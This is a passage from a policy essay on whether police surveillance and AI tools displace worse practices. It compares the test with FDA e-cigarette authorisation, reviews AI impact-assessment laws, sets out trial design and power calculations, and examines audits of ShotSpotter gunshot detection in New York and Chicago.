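American regulators already apply much of this procedure to e-cigarettes. Makers promote them as a replacement for cigarettes, which are far more dangerous, but e-cigarettes also attract teenagers who have never smoked. Under a 2009 law, a company needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new tobacco product. To get it, the company must show that sales would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation*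 (2025) explains that the agency has to consider the whole population, including how likely existing users are to stop and non-users are to start.

This is similar to comparing displaced acts with uses of the new tool. Congress did not say how many new users one quitter offsets, so the FDA weighs them by judgement. But Congress did put the burden of proof on the company, which loses if it has no good evidence of displacement.

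The FDA also compares some products with a milder alternative. It worries most about sweet flavours, which appeal to teenagers, so it has generally required a flavoured e-cigarette to help adult smokers more than a tobacco-flavoured one. Suppose that in one town a tobacco-flavoured product would get 100 smokers to switch and 20 teenagers to start, while a mango one would get 110 to switch and 320 to start. Compared with nothing, the mango product displaces 110 smokers for 320 new users, a rate of 34%. Compared with the tobacco flavour, it displaces 10 more smokers for 300 more new users, a rate of 3.3%. If the break-even rate were the 4% to 7% estimated for snus, the mango product would easily pass the first comparison and fail the second. A police force makes only the first comparison if it compares its tool just with doing nothing.

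Many applications for flavoured products failed for lack of evidence. Companies had applied for authorisation of more than six million products by the September 2020 deadline. In a July 2021 memo, the FDA told reviewers that an application would probably fail without a randomised trial or a study that followed the same people over time. In August the agency broadened the acceptable evidence to include any study that reliably measured switching over time and compared flavoured with tobacco-flavoured products.

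The Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, describes a typical failure to support a displacement claim. NicQuid had applied to sell e-cigarette liquids in flavours such as strawberry-peach and spearmint. Its surveys questioned people at a single point in time, did not cover its own products and did not compare flavours. Such a survey might find many former smokers among the users of sweet e-cigarettes, but it cannot show whether they would have quit without them. Police forces that count arrests made with a new tool likewise cannot tell from the count whether they would have made those arrests without it. The FDA also rejected the company's promised sales restrictions, because in its experience young people got the products despite such measures.

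The makers of flavours such as "Iced Pineapple Express" took the FDA to court, arguing that it had told applicants they would not need long studies and then rejected them for not having any. The Fifth Circuit agreed, but in April 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out most of that decision. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion held that the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its earlier guidance on evidence, on comparing flavours and on types of device. The Court sent back the narrower question of whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans had affected the outcome.

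The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have made its standard a formal rule, with a chance for the public to comment. According to Tobacco Law Blog's *Fifth Circuit Finds FDA's Flavored ENDS PMTA Standard Requires Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held in August 2026 that the agency did not need to, and within ten days the Fifth Circuit held that it did. The Fifth Circuit pointed to refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products and concluded that staff had rejected applications with a box-ticking exercise. It cancelled the refusal issued to NicQuid but did not say that the demand for evidence was unreasonable. Anyone designing a similar test for police technology could avoid much of this kind of litigation by publishing the evidence requirements before inviting bids.

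The FDA authorised menthol e-cigarettes from Juul and NJOY after the companies showed that menthol users were significantly more likely to quit or cut down on cigarettes than users of tobacco flavours. In May 2026 it authorised its first fruit flavours, from Glas, on weaker evidence. Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that smokers who tried Glas products were much more likely to switch completely over three months, but that mango and blueberry did not do significantly better than tobacco flavour. The FDA said Glas did not have to show an added benefit for adults because young people were unlikely to use e-cigarettes that have to be unlocked.

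That reasoning is sound if the lock works, because a product that attracts almost no new users needs to displace very little smoking to be a net benefit. But the argument then depends entirely on the lock, and the FDA had been sceptical of other companies' safeguards. Health groups and politicians condemned the decision.

The standard also has drawbacks. In a lawsuit against the FDA, the tobacco company Altria (2026) complains of a backlog of millions of applications and of decisions made long after the 180-day legal deadline. Altria wants to sell these products, but if some of them would help smokers quit, the delay harms those smokers. Refusals also do not keep products off the shelves. The FDA found that after it cracked down on sweet cartridges such as Juul's, young people moved to disposable e-cigarettes in the same flavours.

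### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Displacement is harder to study in policing than in smoking. A smoker decides for himself whether to switch to e-cigarettes and gets most of the benefit, but it is the officer who decides whether to use a lie detector instead of beating a suspect. A study of displacement therefore has to follow officers, who may not want researchers watching them. Smokers will also tell a survey how much they smoke, whereas police have strong reasons to hide torture. The harm of cigarettes is also much better established than the harm of face scans.

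The FDA can assume that people will keep smoking because Congress has barred it from banning cigarettes altogether. Torture is already illegal, so a government that proposes a tool to reduce it must explain why it cannot enforce its own law. Comparing the tool with a rival measure, such as enforcement, is therefore more important for police tools than for tobacco.

Unlike an e-cigarette liquid, a face recognition system can also change after its trial. The company can update the software every few months, and the police can change the watchlist in an afternoon, so the trial results may soon be out of date. The approval could specify which changes require a new test. The change most likely to matter is a new use. For example, a police force might first scan faces to find wanted murderers and later add people with unpaid fines.

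The last difference is that the FDA judges companies, whereas a government that buys surveillance technology is usually both the applicant and the judge. Copying the tobacco test would therefore require an outside body, such as a court or an elected council, with the power to refuse approval.

### What the law asks of AI buyers

Several governments do require officials to assess an AI system before using it. Their rules differ in what they ask about benefits and alternatives.

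| Rule | In force | What it asks about benefits or alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights impact assessment | From December 2027 for most covered systems | Nothing in its list of required contents |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Since 2019 | Expected benefits, non-automated alternatives and the consequences of not using the system |
| US rules for high-impact federal AI | Since April 2025, with a year to comply | Expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis |
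| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | Since 2018 | Alternatives, and why each is inadequate |

None of them requires proof that a worse practice will fall.

The European assessment, required by Article 27 of the AI Act, applies mainly to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, the law requires six categories of information, covering how, when and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected and how, who will supervise it, and what happens if something goes wrong. A police force could complete all six truthfully even if the system would not replace any existing practice.

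The duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The rules for systems in sensitive areas such as policing, migration and welfare now apply from 2 December 2027. They cover systems already in use by then only if the design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring their older systems into compliance by 2 August 2030. A police force that buys software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before having to assess it, which is too late for a check before adoption.

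Another part of the AI Act comes closer to a displacement test. Since February 2025, police who want to use live face recognition in public have had to consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it. But the harm here is crime or a threat to life, so a force does not have to say how many searches its cameras will replace.

Canada's assessment is a questionnaire that scores a system's risk based on things such as how its decisions affect people's rights. A department that gets at least 80% of the points for safeguards has its risk score cut by 15%. The final score places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as outside review and a human making the final decision, and systems at the highest level need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on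 Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to release the results before a system goes into production.

The Canadian assessment's questions about alternatives and about not using the system touch on two premises of a substitution argument. Officials can answer them in a few sentences, and a poor answer does not stop the project, but critics can quote the published answers if the promised benefit never appears. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that users of the assessment include the employment and transport departments and the federal police.

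In April 2025, a memo from the White House budget office set minimum practices for "high-impact" federal AI, roughly meaning systems on which officials base decisions that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test each system, assess its impact and keep monitoring it. They had a year to comply or stop using the system. Agencies could use a displacement rate to measure expected benefit, but they may choose an easier metric, such as time saved. The memo does not bind city police, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive its requirements.

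More than twenty American cities and counties have surveillance ordinances, and Oakland's comes closest to requiring a comparison with an alternative. The police must list the alternatives they considered, including ones without new technology. The council can approve a purchase only if it decides that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no alternative with a smaller economic cost or effect on civil liberties would be as effective. A council member could use that wording to ask why an order to officers would not work. But the police write the report, and the council can rely on its own judgement without a trial.

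### Do assessments change decisions?

There is little evidence on whether requiring an assessment changes what agencies buy, and there seems to be no study comparing agencies' purchases with and without this requirement. Most AI assessments work like the older environmental assessments required by American law. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that this law prevents agencies from acting without information but not from acting unwisely.

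Individual cases are mostly discouraging. In 2023 San Diego's privacy advisory board recommended that the city reject a police plan for street cameras with number plate readers, but the council approved it anyway. New York has required its police to publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology since 2020, but two years later the city's investigators criticised the policies for boilerplate language and missing detail. When the Department of Homeland Security published its AI inventory for 2025, immigration agents were already using Mobile Fortify, the face recognition phone app, and ICE had not finished the impact assessment that should have preceded its use.

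Assessments may still be useful despite these cases, because a bad proposal that officials drop while drafting leaves little trace. A police department that expects a public argument may never ask for the most intrusive product. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing the proposals departments discuss internally with those they submit.

Amsterdam built software called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and hoped it would be fairer and more accurate than caseworkers' hunches. The first version was biased, so the developers corrected it, and the city then tested it on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The software did no better than caseworkers, and bias reappeared against different groups. The city had done plenty of paperwork by then, but it abandoned the software because of the trial and because officials were willing to accept a bad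 result after years of work. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025.

### Pilots

A pilot can show displacement only if some comparable people or places go without the tool. The most reliable way to choose them is at random, as researchers did with officers in Washington's body camera trial. Random selection makes the two groups similar, including in ways nobody thought to measure.

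The police force in the example cannot randomise officers, since everyone who walks past a camera is scanned whichever officer is nearby. It could randomise neighbourhoods instead, but this works less well when there are few of them. With only ten, a gang war in one could hide the effect of the cameras. Officers may also carry new habits into neighbourhoods without cameras, and wanted people may avoid the streets that have them. Leaving a gap between neighbourhoods with cameras and those without reduces both problems.

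To test the theory that officers will obey an order only if they have cameras, the force could divide its neighbourhoods at random into four groups:

- no change
- the order to stop searching without intelligence
- the cameras
- both the order and the cameras.

If searches fall as much with the order alone as with the order and the cameras together, the cameras aren't needed to reduce searches. If searches fall only where officers have both, the substitution argument is right, and the force has evidence that few advocates of new tools have had.

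A council that does not want to deny anyone the tool is more likely to approve a staggered rollout, in which every neighbourhood eventually gets it and a lottery decides the order. If two of twelve neighbourhoods start every three months, researchers can compare each pair with those still waiting over the same months, so that a hot summer does not distort the result. But the comparison group shrinks and finally disappears, so an effect that takes two years to develop, such as officers finding new uses for the cameras, would show up too late to be measured this way. Planners of a staggered rollout also tend to assume that the city will keep the tool, so the council should decide beforehand at which stage it could still stop the rollout.

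Calling a system a pilot can be a way to avoid scrutiny. Canada's directive covers systems in production but not those in test environments, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The American federal memo exempts limited pilots from its minimum practices under certain conditions. In 2024, San Francisco voters allowed police to use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before the city approves a policy for it. An exemption makes sense for software running on old records, but an arrest made during a pilot affects the person as much as any other arrest. A trial on real people needs its own assessment and an end date.

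A small pilot, such as a trial in twelve neighbourhoods, would miss a tool's effect on legislators. Sweeping machines, for example, may have helped bring about the ban on climbing boys. The pilot could also miss effects that appear only once the tool is cheap and familiar.

### How many events a trial needs

Many trials of police tools have been too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for. Whether a trial is large enough depends mostly on how many events it records, such as beatings or searches, and much less on how many officers it includes.

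Suppose two equal groups of police stations would each have N beatings over the trial, and the tool cuts them by a fraction f in one group. The expected gap between the groups is fN. Counts of separate events vary by chance with a standard deviation of about the square root of the count, so the gap has a standard deviation of √(N + N(1 − f)). Researchers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the tool does nothing, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. To meet both standards, the gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for N gives

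N = 2.8² × (2 − f) / f²

For a 20% fall, N is 7.84 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 350.

| Fall the trial should detect | Events needed in the group without the tool |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 |
| 20% | about 350 |
| 10% | about 1,500 |
| 5% | about 6,100 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many events. Rialto's trial recorded 17 uses of force on shifts without cameras, too few to reliably detect even a 50% drop in force.

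A trial can easily collect enough events when the practice is common. The invented force makes 20,000 searches a year, so half of its neighbourhoods would pass 350 searches in about two weeks. Clustering makes this harder, since one active sergeant can account for dozens of searches. If clustering doubles the variance of the count, the trial needs about twice as many events, and it needs enough neighbourhoods for differences between sergeants to average out.

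By the same calculation, a trial would take years to test a tool's effect on a rare abuse. India's government reported an average of 134 deaths a year in police custody in the five years to March 2022. In a nationwide trial that gave half of police stations a new tool, the other half would take more than five years to reach 350 deaths. Chicago recorded 733 firearm incidents in eleven years, so a trial that divided its police in two would take more than ten years.

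A researcher can shorten the wait by adding more police forces or by counting a more common harm. If interviewers spoke in confidence to people leaving police custody, and 10% said an officer had hit them, a trial could detect a fall to 8% with about 3,200 interviews in each group. A state government could afford a survey that large. But officers may stop slapping people while continuing the worst abuse, so a fall in the common harm may not mean a fall in the rare one.

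A trial can also detect a fall without showing that the tool breaks even. If a trial with 350 events in the untreated group measured a 20% fall, the data would be consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 6% to 34%. That is good evidence of some displacement. But a force that needs a 20% fall to justify the tool, as in the face recognition example and the earlier one with 10,000 lie detector tests, would still not know whether the tool had done more good than harm.

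The force therefore has to say in advance whether the best estimate or the low end of the range must exceed the break-even rate. Using the best estimate would be reasonable for a mild tool that is easy to withdraw. For forced tests or permanent cameras, the low end would be safer, even though it requires a larger trial and means rejecting some tools that work.

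## How can a displacement claim be checked after adoption?

Many agencies adopt a tool without a trial, and even a good trial cannot show how officers will use the tool once it is cheap and familiar, so displacement claims have to be checked after adoption. By then there are more events to count, but the evaluator can no longer choose who goes without the tool and often depends on figures from the agency that bought it.

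### What to count

Agencies tend to publish figures on the tool's use, such as scans, tests or arrests. In hQ − HD, those figures help estimate Q, the number of uses, but not D, the number of old acts displaced. A police force that runs 1,000 lie detector tests and gets 300 confessions may have beaten as many suspects as before. Accuracy scores don't help estimate D either, because an officer can beat a suspect after a correct result as easily as after a wrong one.

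An evaluator who wants to weigh displacement against the tool's own harm has to count:

- the old practice itself, in the same way for several years before and after adoption
- every use of the tool, including those that led nowhere
- the people on whom officers used the tool, and how many of them belong to the group that used to suffer the abuse
- abuse in the places and forms to which it could move, such as private houses, another agency's cells or the unmarked methods that Rejali describes.

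### A worked example

Suppose that ten police stations get a lie detector and ten similar stations do not. These numbers are invented.

| Suspects beaten | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stations with the machine | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Stations without it | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Difference | | | −30 |

If beatings fell by 50 where police adopted an AI tool and by 20 where they did not, the police could truthfully report 50 fewer beatings, but only 30 of that drop could be attributed to the tool. This calculation is called difference-in-differences.

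Suppose researchers interview people leaving custody and learn that officers at the first ten stations beat 25 suspects in private houses, which they had not done before. The estimate of beatings prevented by the machine would then fall from 30 to 5. The researchers would also have to interview people leaving custody at the other ten stations, because if officers there had also started using private houses and beaten 25 people in them, the estimate would go back to 30.

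If the stations ran 1,000 tests, and each test does 1 unit of harm while a beating does 50, the break-even rate is 2%. The three estimates then lead to different conclusions.

| Estimate | Beatings prevented | Displacement rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 50 | 5% | 1,500 units lower |
| Difference-in-differences | 30 | 3% | 500 units lower |
| The same, counting private houses | 5 | 0.5% | 750 units higher |

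Numbers this small also vary by chance. If the beatings are independent events, the estimate of −30 has a standard deviation of about √(200 + 150 + 200 + 180) = 27, so the data are consistent with anything from 83 fewer beatings to 23 more. Five years of identical figures would add up to 150 fewer beatings with a standard deviation of about 60, which would be fairly good evidence that the machine displaced some beatings.

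### What difference-in-differences assumes

The evaluator wants to know 150 − C, where C is the number of beatings the first ten stations would have had without the machine. Nobody can observe C. Difference-in-differences assumes parallel trends, meaning that beatings at those stations would have changed by the same amount as elsewhere, so C − 200 = 180 − 200 and C = 180. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) derives the method step by step and shows that it also assumes no anticipation, meaning that the prospect of the tool had not already changed the "before" figure.

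The parallel-trends assumption often fails because agencies buy tools after a bad year. If the first ten stations usually had 170 beatings and 200 was a spike, the number would probably have fallen to about 170 without the machine, so the machine prevented only about 20. Anticipation can bias the estimate the other way. If commanders had already cut beatings from 220 to 200 while preparing for the machine, as New Jersey's judges may have cut detention before bail reform, the true effect is −50 beatings.

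Evaluators usually check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, as Ba and Grogger did for patrol officers and sergeants in their study of Chicago's Tasers. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) notes that a gap in those years could come from anticipation, different trends or both, and gives a way to work out which effects remain plausible if both are present to a limited extent. Even a perfect match before adoption can't rule out the effect of something else that changed when the tool arrived.

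The two groups may also start at different levels. If the adopting stations had begun with 400 beatings while beatings elsewhere fell from 200 to 180, the expected number without the tool could be 380 (the same drop of 20) or 360 (the same drop of 10%). Both are defensible, so the evaluator should choose one before she sees the result.

### Lotteries and trend lines

Even after adoption, a city could switch a tool off for six months in randomly chosen districts. Random assignment removes the need to assume parallel trends.

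A randomised comparison assumes that what happens in one group does not affect the other. This was a problem in the body camera trials, since officers could carry habits between shifts or meet officers from the other group at the same calls. *Preventing treatment spillover contamination in criminological field experiments* recommends keeping the groups separate, even if this leaves a smaller sample.

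Sometimes everyone gets the tool on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. Evaluators can then use an interrupted time series. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the usual version, segmented regression, which in its basic form fits the equation

Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂P + β₃s

Yₜ is the count of abuse in period t, P is 0 before the tool and 1 after it, and s is the time since adoption. β₁ is the trend before adoption, β₂ is any immediate jump at adoption, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterward. If there were 260, 240, 220 and 200 beatings in the four years before the machine, the trend would give 180 for the next year. A count of 150 would again mean an estimated effect of −30.

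This design assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. The first assumption can fail because trends bend. Beatings that fall by 20 a year from 200 would reach zero in ten years, which nobody should expect. The second assumption failed in New Jersey, where the risk score and the near-ban on cash bail started on the same day. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also tell analysts to decide in advance what kind of change they expect, such as a sudden drop or a gradual one. An analyst who tries every shape will probably find one that fits.

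### When the tool changes the records

ShotSpotter, a gunshot detection system, shows how a tool can distort the figures used to judge it. Microphones on buildings and lampposts pick up loud bangs, software flags those that may be gunfire, and a reviewer at the company listens before alerting the police. The company, now called SoundThinking, sells the system mainly as a faster way to reach shooting scenes, so audits of the system test that claim rather than whether it displaces an abuse. Auditors of any police tool would run into the same problems, though.

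One problem is that people change what they report. A study of St. Louis found that emergency calls about gunfire fell by about 30% after the sensors arrived, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80% and crime did not fall significantly. Either calls or responses alone would be a misleading measure of shootings. Duke Law's *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) found the same split in Fayetteville, North Carolina, where calls fell citywide while total notifications rose in the covered zones. The University of Michigan (2026) attributes such falls in calls to less reporting, which seems right, since people who think a microphone has already alerted the police have less reason to phone.

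A new complaint system can hide a decline in abuse. If a police force opens a confidential hotline in the same month it buys a lie detector, recorded abuse may rise even if officers beat fewer people.

Definitions can change the result just as much. SoundThinking's website claimed that ShotSpotter was 97% accurate from 2019 to 2021, according to *The Effect of ShotSpotter Technology on Police Response Times* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2023). The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (June 2024) found that police could confirm a shooting after only 8% to 20% of alerts. These results could be compatible if they count unconfirmed alerts differently. In June 2023, New York police answered 940 alerts, confirmed 122 shootings, ruled out gunfire 47 times and could not tell in the other 771 cases. If an alert counts as correct unless police rule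 out gunfire, the system was 95% accurate that month. If it counts only when police confirm a shooting, the figure is 13%. The true accuracy is somewhere in between, because a bullet that hits nobody may leave no trace that officers can find in the dark.

The agency that bought the tool usually keeps the records needed to check the claim. About 45% of police arrival times were missing from the Chicago data that Topper and Ferrazares obtained, probably because officers had not logged them. If officers forget more often when they are busy, the longest delays will be missing from the data. Chicago's police published a report saying that they reached ShotSpotter alerts faster than 911 calls, but eight professors told South Side Weekly that it lacked key statistical measures. Even randomised trials can depend on the adopter's records. Police1, a trade publication, describes a camera trial whose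 use-of-force figures came entirely from officers' own reports, which nobody checked against the footage.

### Outside sources

Hospital records can show whether police records have become less complete. Suppose police recorded 200 violent incidents by officers before adopting a tool and 150 after. Researchers then search police files for hospital patients who say an officer injured them, and find 40% of these patients before adoption and 30% after. The best estimate of the true total is 200/0.4 = 500 incidents before and 150/0.3 = 500 after, so the fall would be entirely in recording. This assumes that police are as likely to record incidents that lead to a hospital visit as those that do not. That may be wrong, but the comparison would still alert an evaluator to a change in recording.

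Injury counts can also replace a figure that the tool distorts. Pittsburgh's controller, the city's elected auditor, found that gunshot injuries did not seem to have fallen since the sensors arrived, TribLive reports. Sensors can change who calls the police, but they influence injury counts much less. Hospital records are weaker evidence of torture, because police can keep a prisoner away from doctors or choose methods that leave no injuries to treat.

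Surveys reach people who never complain. When New York tested body cameras, researchers phoned random samples of residents in precincts with and without the cameras. Views of the police did not differ significantly between the two groups, even among residents who had recently dealt with an officer. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on police files, but phone surveys tend to miss homeless people and prisoners, who may be the most likely to suffer abuse.

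For people in custody, the best source is often an inspector who arrives without warning and talks to prisoners alone. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which states can join separately, provides for such visits by a United Nations body and by national inspectors. Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016) compared 16 countries over 30 years and found that safeguards in detention, such as prompt access to a lawyer and a doctor, were most strongly associated with less torture. Monitoring visits had a smaller association, and complaint bodies had no measurable one. A comparison of countries cannot prove that the visits reduced torture, but these results are a reason not to rely on complaints.

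Workers can report abuse they suffer or see. An evaluator of AI moderation could survey reviewers before the software arrives and again after the reviewers leave their jobs, when they have less to fear from the employer. Police officers may also be franker in an anonymous survey than in an official report, as the answers to the Common Cause survey in India suggest. But officers will stop answering honestly if they think a commander can identify them.

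### Auditing gunshot detection

New York's contract shows how a performance target can reward the wrong thing. It required ShotSpotter to score at least 90% on this formula:

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so it scored 105/135 = 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, even if they were all for fireworks, it would have scored 270/300 = 90% and met the target.

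The auditors also tested the police department's main defence of ShotSpotter, that it gets officers to the scene faster. They found that officers reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than 911 calls about shots fired outdoors. Public data had suggested a gap of five minutes, but that figure came from comparing the alerts with all critical calls, including burglaries. The smaller gap could still save someone who is bleeding, and it doesn't include the time people take to decide to call. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023. However, officers also spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they could not confirm.

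The auditors asked the police not to renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The police replied that an evaluation before then was not feasible, although almost six months remained. In February 2025 the comptroller, Brad Lander, sent the renewal back, but only for breaches of procurement rules. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) explains that his office has no power to reject a contract for poor performance. Less than two weeks later, SoundThinking (2025) announced a renewal worth about $21.8 million.

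The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers what police did after 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The share is 10.9% if the 16.6% of alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

The inspector general's staff also read a sample of 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter without matching a particular alert. In ten of them, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area, either to justify stopping someone or to explain what they did during the stop. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest. In these cases officers used the tool as a new reason for an old practice, which makes it a complement. The sample is too small to show how common this was. The National Institute of Justice summarises other research, in Chicago and Kansas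 City, that found no more enforcement after alerts than after 911 calls. But even if officers are no more likely to stop someone after an alert than after a 911 call, more alerts can mean more stops in total, which would be a scale effect.

### What happened when Chicago switched it off

Chicago ended its ShotSpotter contract in September 2024, so researchers could see what changed when a tool was removed. In May 2026 the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reported that police were reaching the most urgent emergencies, excluding gunshot calls, 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors. Mayor Brandon Johnson presented this as proof that his policies worked.

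The headline figure is a before-and-after comparison, and critics were right to object to it. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* (2026) and SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* both point out that the project compared a spring and summer with sensors to an autumn and winter without them, when police get fewer urgent calls. Response times also improved in areas that had never had sensors. The project's website gives enough information to correct for both problems.

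| Minutes faster without the sensors | Areas that had sensors | Other areas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before and after the shutdown | 4.22 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| First nine months of 2024 and of 2025 | 2.36 | 1.10 | 1.26 |

The best estimate from these figures is therefore 1.26 minutes, less than a third of the headline figure. The parallel-trends assumption is still doubtful, because the sensors were in the most violent parts of the city, where the nationwide fall in crime would free up more officers. Robert Vargas, who led the analysis, told a council committee that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

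Stronger evidence comes from Chicago's installation of the sensors, which reached police districts at different times. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2026) uses those differences in timing to estimate the sensors' effect. For calls unrelated to gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%. The missing records make the arrival figure less reliable, but the dispatch records were complete. In the earlier draft, the delays were worse on days with fewer officers on duty, as one would expect if alerts were using up their time. City Journal doubts that the alerts could matter much, because only 2,000 to 3,000 a month had no matching 911 call, compared with at least 30,000 urgent calls. That is a fair reason to expect a small effect, but response slowed when the sensors were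 installed and sped up when they were removed, which would take two separate coincidences to explain if the sensors weren't the cause.

ShotSpotter thus displaced some police attention to other emergencies. Whether the trade was worth it depends mostly on how many shooting victims it saved. SoundThinking cites an estimate from the University of Chicago Crime Lab, which compared shootings near the boundaries between districts with and without sensors. The death rate was about 4 percentage points lower on the side with sensors, or about 85 lives a year, and the Crime Lab put the chance that the system saves lives on that scale at roughly three in four. If that is right, the lives saved could easily justify a delay of a minute or two elsewhere, unless the delays also led to deaths. An audit that counts only arrests and confirmed shootings would miss both the lives saved and the harm from delays.

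### Do expiry dates work?

An expiry date makes someone decide whether to keep a tool, but they can do so without looking at evidence. Chicago's first large ShotSpotter contract was due to end on 19 August 2021. The city extended it in December 2020, and the inspector general's report on the system came out five days after the original end date.

Several American cities faced the same decision in 2026:

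- Denver's police let their contract lapse after more than a decade, according to Lavezzorio (2026), in *Denver police letting ShotSpotter contract expire after more than a decade*.
- Detroit's council renewed by five votes to four, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026).
- Phoenix renewed for $6 million, although there is little evidence that the technology is effective, as Buchanan (2026), in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, reports.
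- In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the system was still running after the contract had expired, and the city was in new talks with the company, according to Bianchi and Lennon (2026), in *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*.

Davis et al. compared areas of Detroit that got sensors in March 2021 with areas that got them in October 2022. These areas are a better match than violent and quiet districts would be. Violent crime fell by 6.5% and non-violent crime rose by 8.5%, though both changes were borderline statistically significant. Police did not solve more cases. A council could reasonably vote either way on this evidence.

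Even Chicago's decision may not last. In November 2026 the council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a ShotSpotter replacement or explain the delay (Lum, 2026, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*).

Expiry dates in laws have a somewhat better record when an independent body has already evaluated the programme. The National Security Agency collected the phone records of most Americans in bulk under a section of the Patriot Act that would expire unless Congress renewed it. In January 2014 a federal privacy board reported that it could not find a single case where the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection. But Congress had renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden's leaks made the programme public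 in 2013, so the expiry date achieved little while the evidence was secret. Evaluations also achieve little without a deadline or an official willing to act on them. Chicago's police kept their gun violence list for three years after RAND's unfavourable findings.

An expiry clause would work better if it required an outside evaluation to begin a year before the end date, and required the tool to be switched off if no evaluation had been published by then. Under such a clause, New York's police could not have argued that there was no time for an evaluation.

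### Access to data and withdrawal of the old practice

Outsiders can check a claim only if they can get the records. Topper and Ferrazares, like the Justice Project, relied on freedom of information requests for Chicago's data. In New York, even auditors with legal powers had to match two police databases by hand to find how long officers spent on alerts. A duty to publish data can also protect a company from unfair criticism. SoundThinking, for example, found the seasonal problem in the Justice Project's figures by checking its public files. The best evidence that publication changes behaviour is the fall in New York's street stops after the figures became public, although that also took years of lawsuits.

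The most direct safeguard is to withdraw the old practice when the new tool is introduced. Judges in Kentucky got a risk score but kept the power to set cash bail, and releases barely rose. New Jersey almost abolished cash bail, and jailing people on small bail amounts nearly disappeared. The two states differ in many other ways, but the gap is large, and Kentucky's result is what one would expect when judges can keep using the old practice.

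Withdrawing a practice also gives people a reason to find another way to achieve the same end, so an evaluator has to look for substitutes. New Jersey's judges could not go back to setting small bail amounts, but they could order monitoring. A count of people in jail would not include the burden of monitoring on defendants who would once have paid bail and gone home.
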